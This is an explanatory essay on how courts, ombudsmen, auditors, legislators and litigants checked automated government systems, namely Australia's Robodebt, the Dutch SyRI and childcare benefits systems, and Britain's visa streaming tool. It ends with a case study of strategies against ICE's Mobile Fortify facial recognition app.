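From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, the department told the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, its software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated any amount above what the person had reported as proof of an overpayment.

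Suppose someone lived on benefits for half a year and then earned A$26,000 in a job over the other half. Averaging over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The department would demand benefits back even though she had reported her income correctly every fortnight.

Officials had reason to expect this. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), which condenses the Royal Commission's findings, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that how income was assessed would not change.

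### What officials did with each finding

| Date | Check | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | Accepted all eight recommendations and cited the report as a defense |
| 2017 | Senate inquiry | Told senators that the method had not changed |
| Up to 2019 | Tribunal rulings against averaged debts | Kept averaging |
| Early 2019 | First Federal Court case | Cancelled the plaintiff's debt and argued that a ruling was pointless |
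| November 2019 | Second Federal Court case | Conceded, and ended the scheme |
| June 2021 | Class action | Paid A$112 million without admitting liability |
| July 2023 | Royal Commission | A new government accepted almost every recommendation, at least in principle |
| June 2026 | Reopened class action | Agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about the scheme in five months, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The office opened an investigation in January 2017. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by one of the Royal Commission's senior lawyers, describes how the departments prepared for it. Social Services got a new opinion from the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice. The commission found that this opinion was wrong and resulted from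 pressure from above. The department gave the Ombudsman both opinions and incorrectly explained that Human Services had adjusted the scheme since the first one.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) report on Robodebt, released on April 10, criticized poor planning, testing and communication but also found that the system "is capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). Ministers and both departments then used the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times, and faulted the acting ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice.

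In 2018 the Commonwealth Ombudsman again questioned the legality of income averaging, and officials replied that they were using the best evidence available. In April 2019 the Ombudsman reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman 2019). Seven months later the government admitted that the debts had no legal basis.

A GAO audit or an inspector general's review could fail in the same way. If the auditors ask only how well an agency runs a system, their report can help the agency keep a system it has no right to run. Human Services could easily accept all eight recommendations because none of them required it to stop averaging.

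### The Senate inquiry

The government did not control the Senate, so senators could start an inquiry in February 2017 without the government's consent, which an American minority party can't do. Human Services told the committee in writing that it had not changed how it calculated differences in income, and a senior official repeated the claim at a hearing in March. Greggery writes that evidence given to the Royal Commission showed the claim was known to be untrue.

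Even so, the commission couldn't use the Senate testimony against the officials who gave it, because Australian law prevents courts and similar inquiries from relying on statements to Parliament to attack a speaker's honesty. The commission had to prove the deception from the departments' files. A second Senate inquiry ended in May 2022 with a report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), whose full title calls for a Royal Commission.

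### The A$92 case

Many people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions and repeatedly rejected averaging. None of those cases reached the Federal Court, and Human Services kept using the method on everyone else. In July 2017 a leading barrister, Peter Hanks, told a conference attended by the departments' lawyers why averaging was unlawful. The chief lawyer at Human Services dismissed his argument in advice to the head of the department.

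In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a Federal Court case for Madeleine Masterton, a university student. The government's solicitors said in March that the case "does not appear to be hopeless", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Human Services then found that it had counted some of her income twice. It cut her debt to about A$700, reduced that to zero, and argued that the court no longer had anything useful to decide.

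Legal Aid had a second client, Deanna Amato, whose debt the department could not recalculate to zero and whose tax refund the government had taken. In September the solicitor-general, one of the government's top lawyers, advised that the scheme was unlawful. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded by letter on November 25, the week before the hearing, that the averaged debt, the 10 percent penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful. In its orders, the court called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational" in the legal sense, Information Age reported. She received A$92 in interest.

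The government could end one plaintiff's case by giving her what she wanted. A second plaintiff prevented this, which is a reason for anyone challenging a similar system to include more than one plaintiff.

### How the documents changed the price

Lawyers had filed a class action days before the concession. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the settlement, so the A$112 million settlement mostly compensated people for the time they were without their money. The court also declared the averaged debts invalid, which makes the method hard to revive without a new law.

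The judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. That was a fair reading of the evidence the plaintiffs had obtained, but many important documents had not come out in the lawsuit.

After Australia's government changed in May 2022, the new Labor government set up a Royal Commission into Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme. A Royal Commission is an independent inquiry that can compel documents and sworn testimony. This one heard more than 100 witnesses and collected over 900,000 documents, and the government gave up its right to keep the solicitor-general's advice secret. The final report, in July 2023, described deliberate efforts to hide the scheme's legal problem from ministers and the Ombudsman.

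Two members of the class action used the new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement. They argued that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which roughly means knowingly or recklessly abusing their powers. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement on June 23, 2026. The A$548.5 million settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

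The consequences for individual officials were lighter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer them for prosecution because some of their key admissions to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court.

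### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with power to audit them. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, some only in principle. It rejected the remaining one, which would have made Cabinet documents easier to obtain. Greggery says the departments had wrongly labeled documents as Cabinet papers to refuse requests for them.

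In August 2025 the Ombudsman's office reported on software that cancelled payments to job seekers who missed their obligations. This time it checked whether the system complied with the statute, which it had failed to do in 2017. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost theirs unlawfully.

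The wider legal framework is still missing, although from December 10, 2026, an amended privacy law requires organizations to tell the public when they use software to make significant decisions with personal information.

### SyRI and the cost of secrecy in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined tax, benefit, housing, debt and other records to pick out addresses for fraud investigation. Municipalities used it mostly in poorer neighborhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued. Dutch law lets organizations sue in the public interest, so they did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

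The Dutch government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behavior to avoid detection. As a result, neither the judges nor the people affected could check how SyRI chose its targets. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law offered too little protection against discrimination, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did not appeal.

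In American national security cases, secrecy can end a lawsuit. In The Hague, the government had to justify its intrusion on privacy, so withholding the evidence weakened its case.

### The childcare benefits scandal

A different Dutch system did far more damage, and the courts were slow to stop it. The tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits, with Dutch nationality as one factor. Staff investigated the applications with the highest scores and often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small error. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

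The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld these all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, with little result. Earlier that year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had advised in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

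Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, as did the parents' lawyers and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. Omtzigt's party was in the governing coalition, so ministers couldn't dismiss his questions as opposition tactics. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021.

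The Dutch government's resignation affected ministers less than it might appear. An election was only two months away, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. The families have waited years for compensation.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is closer to GAO than to a court, tested nine government algorithms and published the results in May 2022. Six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The problems included poor control over an algorithm's performance and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorized access. The audit examined the systems themselves, which an inventory check does not do, but the auditors, like GAO, could only recommend changes.

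In October 2024 the same auditors counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organizations. Only about 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register, and agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

The office that pays student grants had meanwhile repeated some of the tax authority's mistakes. It used a risk score to choose which students to check for fraud. Students with a migration background faced far more checks, although the score did not use nationality. The office stopped using the score in 2023 after journalists reported the pattern, and the government later set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students.

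The SyRI ruling did not end data pooling. A law that critics call "Super SyRI" took effect on March 1, 2025. It lets named partnerships of police, tax officials, municipalities and others combine and analyze personal data. The law sets out each partnership's purpose and some safeguards, so a court might judge it more favorably than SyRI.

### Britain's visa tool and algorithm register

From 2015 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red. It gave people of certain nationalities a higher risk rating. Red applications got closer scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology, argued that using nationality this way was unlawful discrimination. They also argued that the tool reinforced its own ratings, since refusing people from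 one country could justify a higher risk rating for later applicants from that country.

In August 2020, before the case was heard, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, though it did not accept the allegations. The lawsuit therefore changed practice but produced no ruling on the legality of sorting by nationality that later claimants could cite.

The Home Office still uses software to sort people. In 2024 Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents on a tool that recommends which migrants officials should consider for enforcement action. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, which made accepting easier, whatever the policy on human control.

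Britain also has a register in which departments are supposed to describe their algorithmic tools, and it became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had held only 33 records that January, and warned that slow progress on transparency put public trust at risk. Three months later, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which relaxes restrictions on fully automated decisions. If departments leave the register almost empty, people have less information about when the government uses an algorithm in their case.

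### What was present where a system stopped

| System | Who pressed | What the courts did | What came into the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal aid lawyers with two clients | Set a hearing that the government would probably have lost | Legal advice, mostly after the scheme ended |
| SyRI | Civil liberties groups and unions | Ruled the law invalid | Little, and the secrecy decided the case |
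| Childcare benefits | Parents, their lawyers, reporters and two lawmakers | Upheld the demands until 2019 | Internal files, including the 2017 memo |
| Visa tool | Two campaign groups | Never ruled | Enough to show that nationality affected ratings |

A court's power to rule on legality mattered in three of the four cases, but only one of the three ended in a contested judgment. The prospect of losing was enough to make the Australian and British governments back down before a hearing, perhaps because a ruling would have limited what they could build next.

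The Dutch childcare case is the exception, and a serious one. Judges had the power to stop the demands but for years did not use it, partly because they accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. Documents did more there than court rulings. Documents did less to stop Robodebt, because most emerged years later, but they raised total compensation to more than five times the original sum.

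In all four cases, someone outside the government refused to settle for a partial answer. Letters of complaint, tribunal wins and an ombudsman's report gave Australian officials many chances to fix individual cases and continue the program, but Amato's lawyers wanted a ruling on the method.

### How far a parliamentary system differs

In parliamentary systems, lawmakers can remove a government by withdrawing their support, a threat an American president doesn't face. The Dutch case shows that this can force ministers out, but it is a crude remedy. The cabinet fell more than a year after the tax authority's approach began to collapse, and its fall didn't repair any family's finances.

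If a court finds that an agency lacks legal authority for a system, a government with a parliamentary majority can also often protect the system by passing a law that supplies the authority, without the 60 votes that the US Senate usually requires. In late 2025 Australia's parliament retrospectively approved another flawed way of spreading welfare recipients' income across fortnights, which officials had used for decades before 2020. Parliament also set up a compensation scheme, but people could no longer rely on the argument that the calculation itself had been unlawful.

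The bigger difference between countries may be how governments respond to their own lawyers. Australia kept Robodebt going for years despite internal legal warnings, but it conceded within about two months of the solicitor-general's advice. In the case over SAVE, the US citizenship-checking system, the Justice Department defended changes that the agencies' own privacy reviews had faulted, and won a stay from the Supreme Court. Three other governments stopped fighting once a court had ruled against them or seemed about to. Plaintiffs in the United States have to plan for a government that keeps appealing.

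## Choosing instruments: the case of ICE's facial recognition app

Robodebt's opponents needed more than four years to end the scheme, partly because many of the checks they tried first could only fix one person's debt at a time. Someone who wants to change an automated system can avoid some of that delay by identifying four things before choosing an instrument: the goal, who is asking, how far along the system is, and how soon they need an answer. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that federal immigration agents use to scan faces in the street, is a hard test for this procedure because its critics have tried most of the available instruments and agents still use it.

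### Four questions

Start with the goal and the person asking, because together they rule out most of the options.

| Goal | Committee majority | Minority members | People outside Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out | Letter from the chair, then a subpoena | Letter plus a FOIA request; an audit requested by a ranking member | FOIA request, then a lawsuit for the records |
| Delay | Rider that holds back money until GAO has tested the system | Votes withheld from a spending bill that needs 60 senators | Lawsuit asking for early relief |
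| Stop | Rider or other statute | Amendment that wins some majority votes | Lawsuit asking a judge to cancel the decision |
| Repair | Audit required by law, then a follow-up hearing | Request to the inspector general | Tip to the inspector general, or a settlement with outside checks |

The choice of instrument also depends on how far along the system is and whether it is classified. If the agency is still planning it, a spending condition works well, because the agency needs the money and has no users to defend the program. During a pilot, the best time to intervene is just before the agency decides whether to expand. Once thousands of employees rely on a system, limiting what they may do with its output is easier than getting it removed. If the system is classified, outsiders can rarely show a court that it harmed them, so the inspector general and members of Congress with access to the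 secret material are better placed to constrain it.

Timing can override all of these considerations. A judge can rule on an emergency request in about a month, while an audit can take a year and a half and an inspector general's review nearly two years. The timing of riders depends on the budget calendar. If ClaimSort, the fictional fraud program, froze someone's payment last week, that person should go to court. A senator who wants a fairer program in two years can ask for an audit, but should do so now.

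### How Mobile Fortify works

An agent photographs someone's face with a phone. The app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, a matching system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses at airports and borders. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app checks the prints against IDENT, the government's largest collection of biometric records.

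Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives people no chance to decline a scan by its facial recognition app. Agents can scan anyone, whatever their citizenship, and the government keeps the photos and prints for 15 years even if they match nobody. These details come from an internal privacy analysis that 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained through FOIA. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which logs changes in immigration policy, summarizes the analysis. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

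The size of that collection is the main reason to treat a match as a lead and not as proof of identity. Face recognition software measures how similar two images are and returns the closest candidates. At an airport gate, it can compare a traveler with the people booked on the flight. An agent in the street has no such short list, and the person may not be in the database at all. If the software confused two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of 250 million strangers' photos would still produce about 250 false matches. A stricter setting would remove most of them but would also miss more true matches.

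The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published no error rate for the app, so outsiders can't tell where the department set that balance. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) also point out in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that face recognition has historically been less accurate on darker skin. That is a reason to test the app, though it doesn't establish how this software performs.

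The best public account of the app in use comes from an arrest in Oregon. Officers photographed a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the app returned a "similar person" and that the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. The judge noted that only fingerprinting would have settled who she was.

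Another federal judge took a similar view of local police in November 2026. A Kentucky detective had allegedly arrested a man for check fraud solely because of a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after the man showed he had not been at the bank. The judge let the man's lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The ruling doesn't bind ICE, but people its agents arrest after a scan can cite it.

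### The rules DHS removed

Two DHS policies would have made the app harder to use on protesters. A 2023 directive barred the department from using face recognition for indiscriminate monitoring or to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. A 2016 policy allowed mobile apps to collect personal information only when a DHS mission directly required it, and made the department document the reason.

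According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), the directive disappeared from the DHS website between February 14 and 19, 2025, and by about February 25 the department had marked the app policy as archived and outdated. The privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify is dated February 1, 2025, so DHS was preparing the app around the time it made these changes. EPIC infers from the directive's removal and from agents' later conduct that the directive no longer applies.

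Government lawyers answer that a different policy, from 2019, still forbids agents to profile people for exercising First Amendment rights. They produced an email sending that policy to Boston-area ICE officers, dated March 10, 2026, the same day the government filed its response to a lawsuit by observers in Maine. Sending officers the policy after the lawsuit began may still help, but it's poor evidence of what guided them before.

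### What the government says for the app

DHS has mostly declined to discuss Mobile Fortify. In October 2025 it said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Its AI inventory lists the app as in use but includes no monitoring results.

There is still a reasonable case for the app. ICE told staff to use it on people whose identity they didn't know. An agent who can identify a citizen in seconds might let that person go instead of detaining them while someone checks. The fingerprint step is more reliable than the face scan, and an agent without the app may fall back on a guess. But this defense depends on numbers that DHS has and the public doesn't, such as how many people agents released because of a scan and how often fingerprints later contradicted a face match.

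### What critics tried

| Date | Action | Furthest level of effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Press report of a leaked ICE email | Disclosure | App in wide use |
| September 2025 | Letter from nine senators | None visible | ICE has not ended its use |
| January 2026 | Bill to ban the app away from ports of entry | None | Not law |
| February 2026 | Demands during the DHS funding lapse | None on the app | No enacted limit appears to cover it |
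| February 2026 | Oregon order on warrantless arrests | Changed practice, if agents comply | Case still active |
| February 2026 | Maine class action over observers | Disclosure | Request for an injunction pending in mid-October |
| April 2026 | ICE letter to Representative Frost | Disclosure | Evidence in a later lawsuit |
| July 2026 | Minority hearing | Disclosure | No power to compel a follow-up |
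| July 2026 | EPIC lawsuit | None yet | No reported ruling |

### Leaks and letters

404 Media revealed the app on June 26, 2025, based on a leaked email to the ICE division that makes most deportation arrests. Without the leak, Congress might not have known for months what to ask about.

On September 11, nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, urging the agency to stop using the app and asking about its policies and practices. In November a coalition led by EPIC (2025) asked DHS's chief privacy officer to end its use immediately. Neither letter ended its use, and by January 2026 agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago that EPIC cites.

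ICE did answer another letter, from Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat who had asked about the surveillance of protesters. In his reply on April 21, 2026, Lyons confirmed that ICE collects biographic and biometric information to identify people its officers engage with, including those they don't arrest or detain, and that it treats this information as an official government record. Two months earlier, Lyons had told a House committee that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens", according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026).

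Both statements could be literally true if the records sit in ordinary investigative systems rather than a separate list of protesters. The distinction matters little to someone whose name is in those systems. JoAnna Suriani, a lawyer for the Maine observers, called the reply evidence that ICE knowingly keeps records on observers its agents accuse of interfering, according to OPB's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026). EPIC then quoted the letter in its complaint, where a judge could read the answer to Frost's question.

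### The January bill

In January 2026 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. The bill would confine Mobile Fortify to ports of entry, bar DHS from sharing the app with other agencies, and require the department to destroy the images and fingerprints it had already taken from US citizens with it. DHS would have to destroy new scans of citizens at ports of entry within 12 hours.

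The bill had only Democratic sponsors at its launch and needed Republican votes to leave committee. A future version could fix two weaknesses in its text. The bill requires the secretary of homeland security to write standards that ban the app, rather than banning the app itself, which leaves the drafting to the official whose department wants it. It also covers only two named apps and their "successor applications", so ICE could argue that a tool it built alongside them isn't a successor. A ban on using mobile devices to identify people by face, whatever the app is called, would be harder to avoid.

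### The funding lapse as a bargaining tool

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti, both of whom EPIC describes as legal observers. Senate Democrats then used the minority's strongest leverage by refusing to pass a regular DHS budget without limits on immigration enforcement, and the department's annual funding lapsed on February 14.

Democratic leaders asked for a package that included tighter rules on warrants, masks and body cameras, and a ban on databases of protesters. The ban would have covered some of what agents did with Mobile Fortify, but it would not have stopped them from scanning faces to make arrests.

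The funding lapse gave the minority little leverage over ICE because the 2025 budget law had already funded the agency outside the annual bills. ICE agents kept working, while the lapse withheld money from parts of DHS the minority had no quarrel with, and airport screeners missed paychecks. No spending law enacted since appears to restrict the app, and DHS still listed it as in use that June.

A minority in this position probably does better with one narrow demand than with ten broad ones. A requirement to take fingerprints before any arrest that relies on a face match would have been hard to call an attack on immigration enforcement. The requirement would also have had to cover the 2025 funding, which would have meant using the "this or any other Act" wording that Congress used against Total Information Awareness.

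### The Oregon ruling

The most forceful result came from a suit mainly about warrantless arrests, not the app. Innovation Law Lab, a nonprofit law firm, challenged ICE's practice of arresting people in Oregon without warrants. Federal law allows such arrests in immigration cases only if the person is likely to escape before agents can get a warrant. On February 4, 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered agents there to stop making warrantless arrests that don't meet this standard, according to the Associated Press article *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026).

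The judge's written opinion, issued on February 27, described how software had guided the operation. Officers used ELITE, which plots potential targets on a map and gives a "confidence score" for each person's address, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. The people on the map had some "immigration nexus", a category that could include naturalized citizens. One officer testified that the leads were generally not accurate. Officers went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich", ran license plates, followed a van without confirming who was driving, and only then scanned faces.

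The government replied that a January memo from Lyons already told agents to assess and document the risk of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what agents had been doing. The memo came about three months after the suit began, so the suit may have prompted it, but ICE faced similar complaints elsewhere.

The order restricts arrests but not scanning. It still makes a quick match much less useful, because knowing someone's name doesn't show that the person is about to flee. The order lasts while the suit continues, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists activity in the case as recently as November 5. On December 2 a federal judge in Maryland issued a similar order in a case whose plaintiffs include a US citizen who says agents detained him in Annapolis (ImmigrationProf Blog's *Federal Judge Limits Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Maryland*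 (2026)). Only arrest records can show whether agents in either state obey the orders.

### The observers in Maine

Agents in Maine scanned or photographed people who were watching them work, and told some observers they would go on a domestic terrorist watchlist. Two observers, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, sued on February 23 on behalf of a class of people in the same position. They argued that ICE was punishing them for exercising free speech.

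A government lawyer conceded that the agents' threats were improper but said they broke DHS policy. On March 23 Judge John Woodcock denied the women an emergency order. He found no evidence that DHS kept a database of protesters or had entered the two women's details in one, and he thought the harm was unlikely to recur because ICE had disavowed the conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*.

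But the case went on to expedited discovery, and two more plaintiffs joined in April. One of them, Carlyn Williams, had since faced detention and extra screening on returning from Canada. In October the plaintiffs asked for an injunction on the strength of what they had found. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that:

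- an agent had created a record on Williams in an investigative database, and that record led border officers to detain Williams and another plaintiff, Polyxenia Pantos;
- when one team reported that it was with observers, the command center replied "Take em home", a reference to leading people to their own houses;
- the department's official witness testified that agents may do this, and that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique.

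These claims are one side's account of partly redacted evidence, and discovery covered agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. Still, the testimony is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance in March that the agents had acted on their own. The judge had relied on that assurance, much as the justices relied on the government's assurances when they let DOGE into the Social Security files.

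The plaintiffs have dropped their request that the court forbid all collection, which Woodcock had called too broad. They now want Williams's records archived, an end to the watchlist threats and the drives home, and a ban on penalizing them over information agents collected because the plaintiffs were observing. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings through October 16 and no ruling. An injunction on these terms would protect observers from retaliation, but agents could keep scanning faces during arrests.

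### The July hearing and EPIC's lawsuit

On July 15, Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held a shadow hearing on ICE's technology, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026). Like other shadow hearings, it had no power to obtain the app's test results.

Nine days later EPIC and three individuals sued in California. Their complaint comes closest to challenging the data behind the scans. The Privacy Act forbids agencies from keeping records of how people exercise First Amendment rights, unless the records are pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. EPIC argues that DHS adopted a secret policy of recording protesters, never published the notice the act requires, and stored the results where border officers can use them. The plaintiffs are asking the court to cancel the policy.

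Nicole Cleland's experience gives the case a concrete injury, which most people in a database can't show. On January 10, 2026, a Border Patrol agent in Minnesota approached Cleland's car, addressed Cleland by name and mentioned having "facial recognition". Three days later, DHS revoked Cleland's membership in Global Entry, a fast-track program for travelers. But the notice gave no reason, so the link to the scan has to be inferred from the timing. EPIC must also prove that a policy exists, and the government will probably invoke the law enforcement exception and the Supreme Court's recent view that internal directives aren't final decisions.

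### The app reaches local police

While these cases proceeded, DHS was extending face scanning to more users. 404 Media reported in November 2025 that CBP had launched a separate app, Mobile Identify, for local officers who enforce immigration law under agreements with ICE. CBP stopped offering it that December, according to the committee Democrats' summary of the January bill.

ICE had another version of the withdrawn app, called the ICE Task Force Module, which a privacy analysis dates to September 24, 2025. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to offer this version to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Two weeks later, NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some departments already had it. Tracking only the first app by name would have missed this version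 and made the withdrawal look like a success for critics.

Local use also makes oversight harder. GAO and the DHS inspector general can follow the federal data, but arrest reports and body camera footage may belong to a county. Local critics have instruments that Congress lacks, including state public records laws, city councils that can refuse the agreement with ICE, and lawsuits like the one in Kentucky.

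### The missing measurement

None of these actions measured how often the app names the wrong person, which is the number that would matter most. Auditors could get a first estimate with little effort by sampling people whom agents scanned and then arrested and fingerprinted, and counting the cases where the prints contradicted the match. This estimate would leave out everyone the agents released, so the auditors would also need the scan logs.

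The inspector general's review of TSA's cameras took 22 months, so a full review requested in July 2025 might still be unfinished. A request for that count alone, with an early alert if the errors were serious, could have given the senators a figure for the budget fight in February 2026 and the judges in Oregon and Maine firmer evidence than officers' impressions.

The Privacy Act suit also came late. EPIC couldn't easily have sued when DHS removed its rules in February 2025, because nobody had yet suffered an identifiable injury. Cleland had suffered one by mid-January 2026, but the complaint came six months later, after agents had finished their large operations in Minnesota and Maine. In the SAVE case, by comparison, the League of Women Voters sued four months after the expanded system started.

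A better order would have looked something like this:

1. In July 2025, file FOIA requests for the privacy analysis and training material, and send a letter with at least one Republican signature asking how many people agents had scanned and whether the 2023 directive still applied.
2. In the same month, ask the inspector general for the fingerprint comparison.
3. In fall 2025, while Congress was writing the DHS budget, propose one condition on all of ICE's money: no arrest on a face match without fingerprint confirmation.
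4. In January 2026, sue under the Privacy Act for several observers at once, so that DHS couldn't end the case by restoring one person's travel privileges.
5. Once the Oregon opinion came out, put its findings to ICE officials in a hearing or in written questions.

Using the instruments in this order would probably not have removed the app, because the president's party controlled Congress and wanted more deportations. The condition in the third step might still have failed. But the requests in the first two steps needed no majority, and they would have given the senators an error rate, or a documented refusal to provide one, before they had to decide what to demand.
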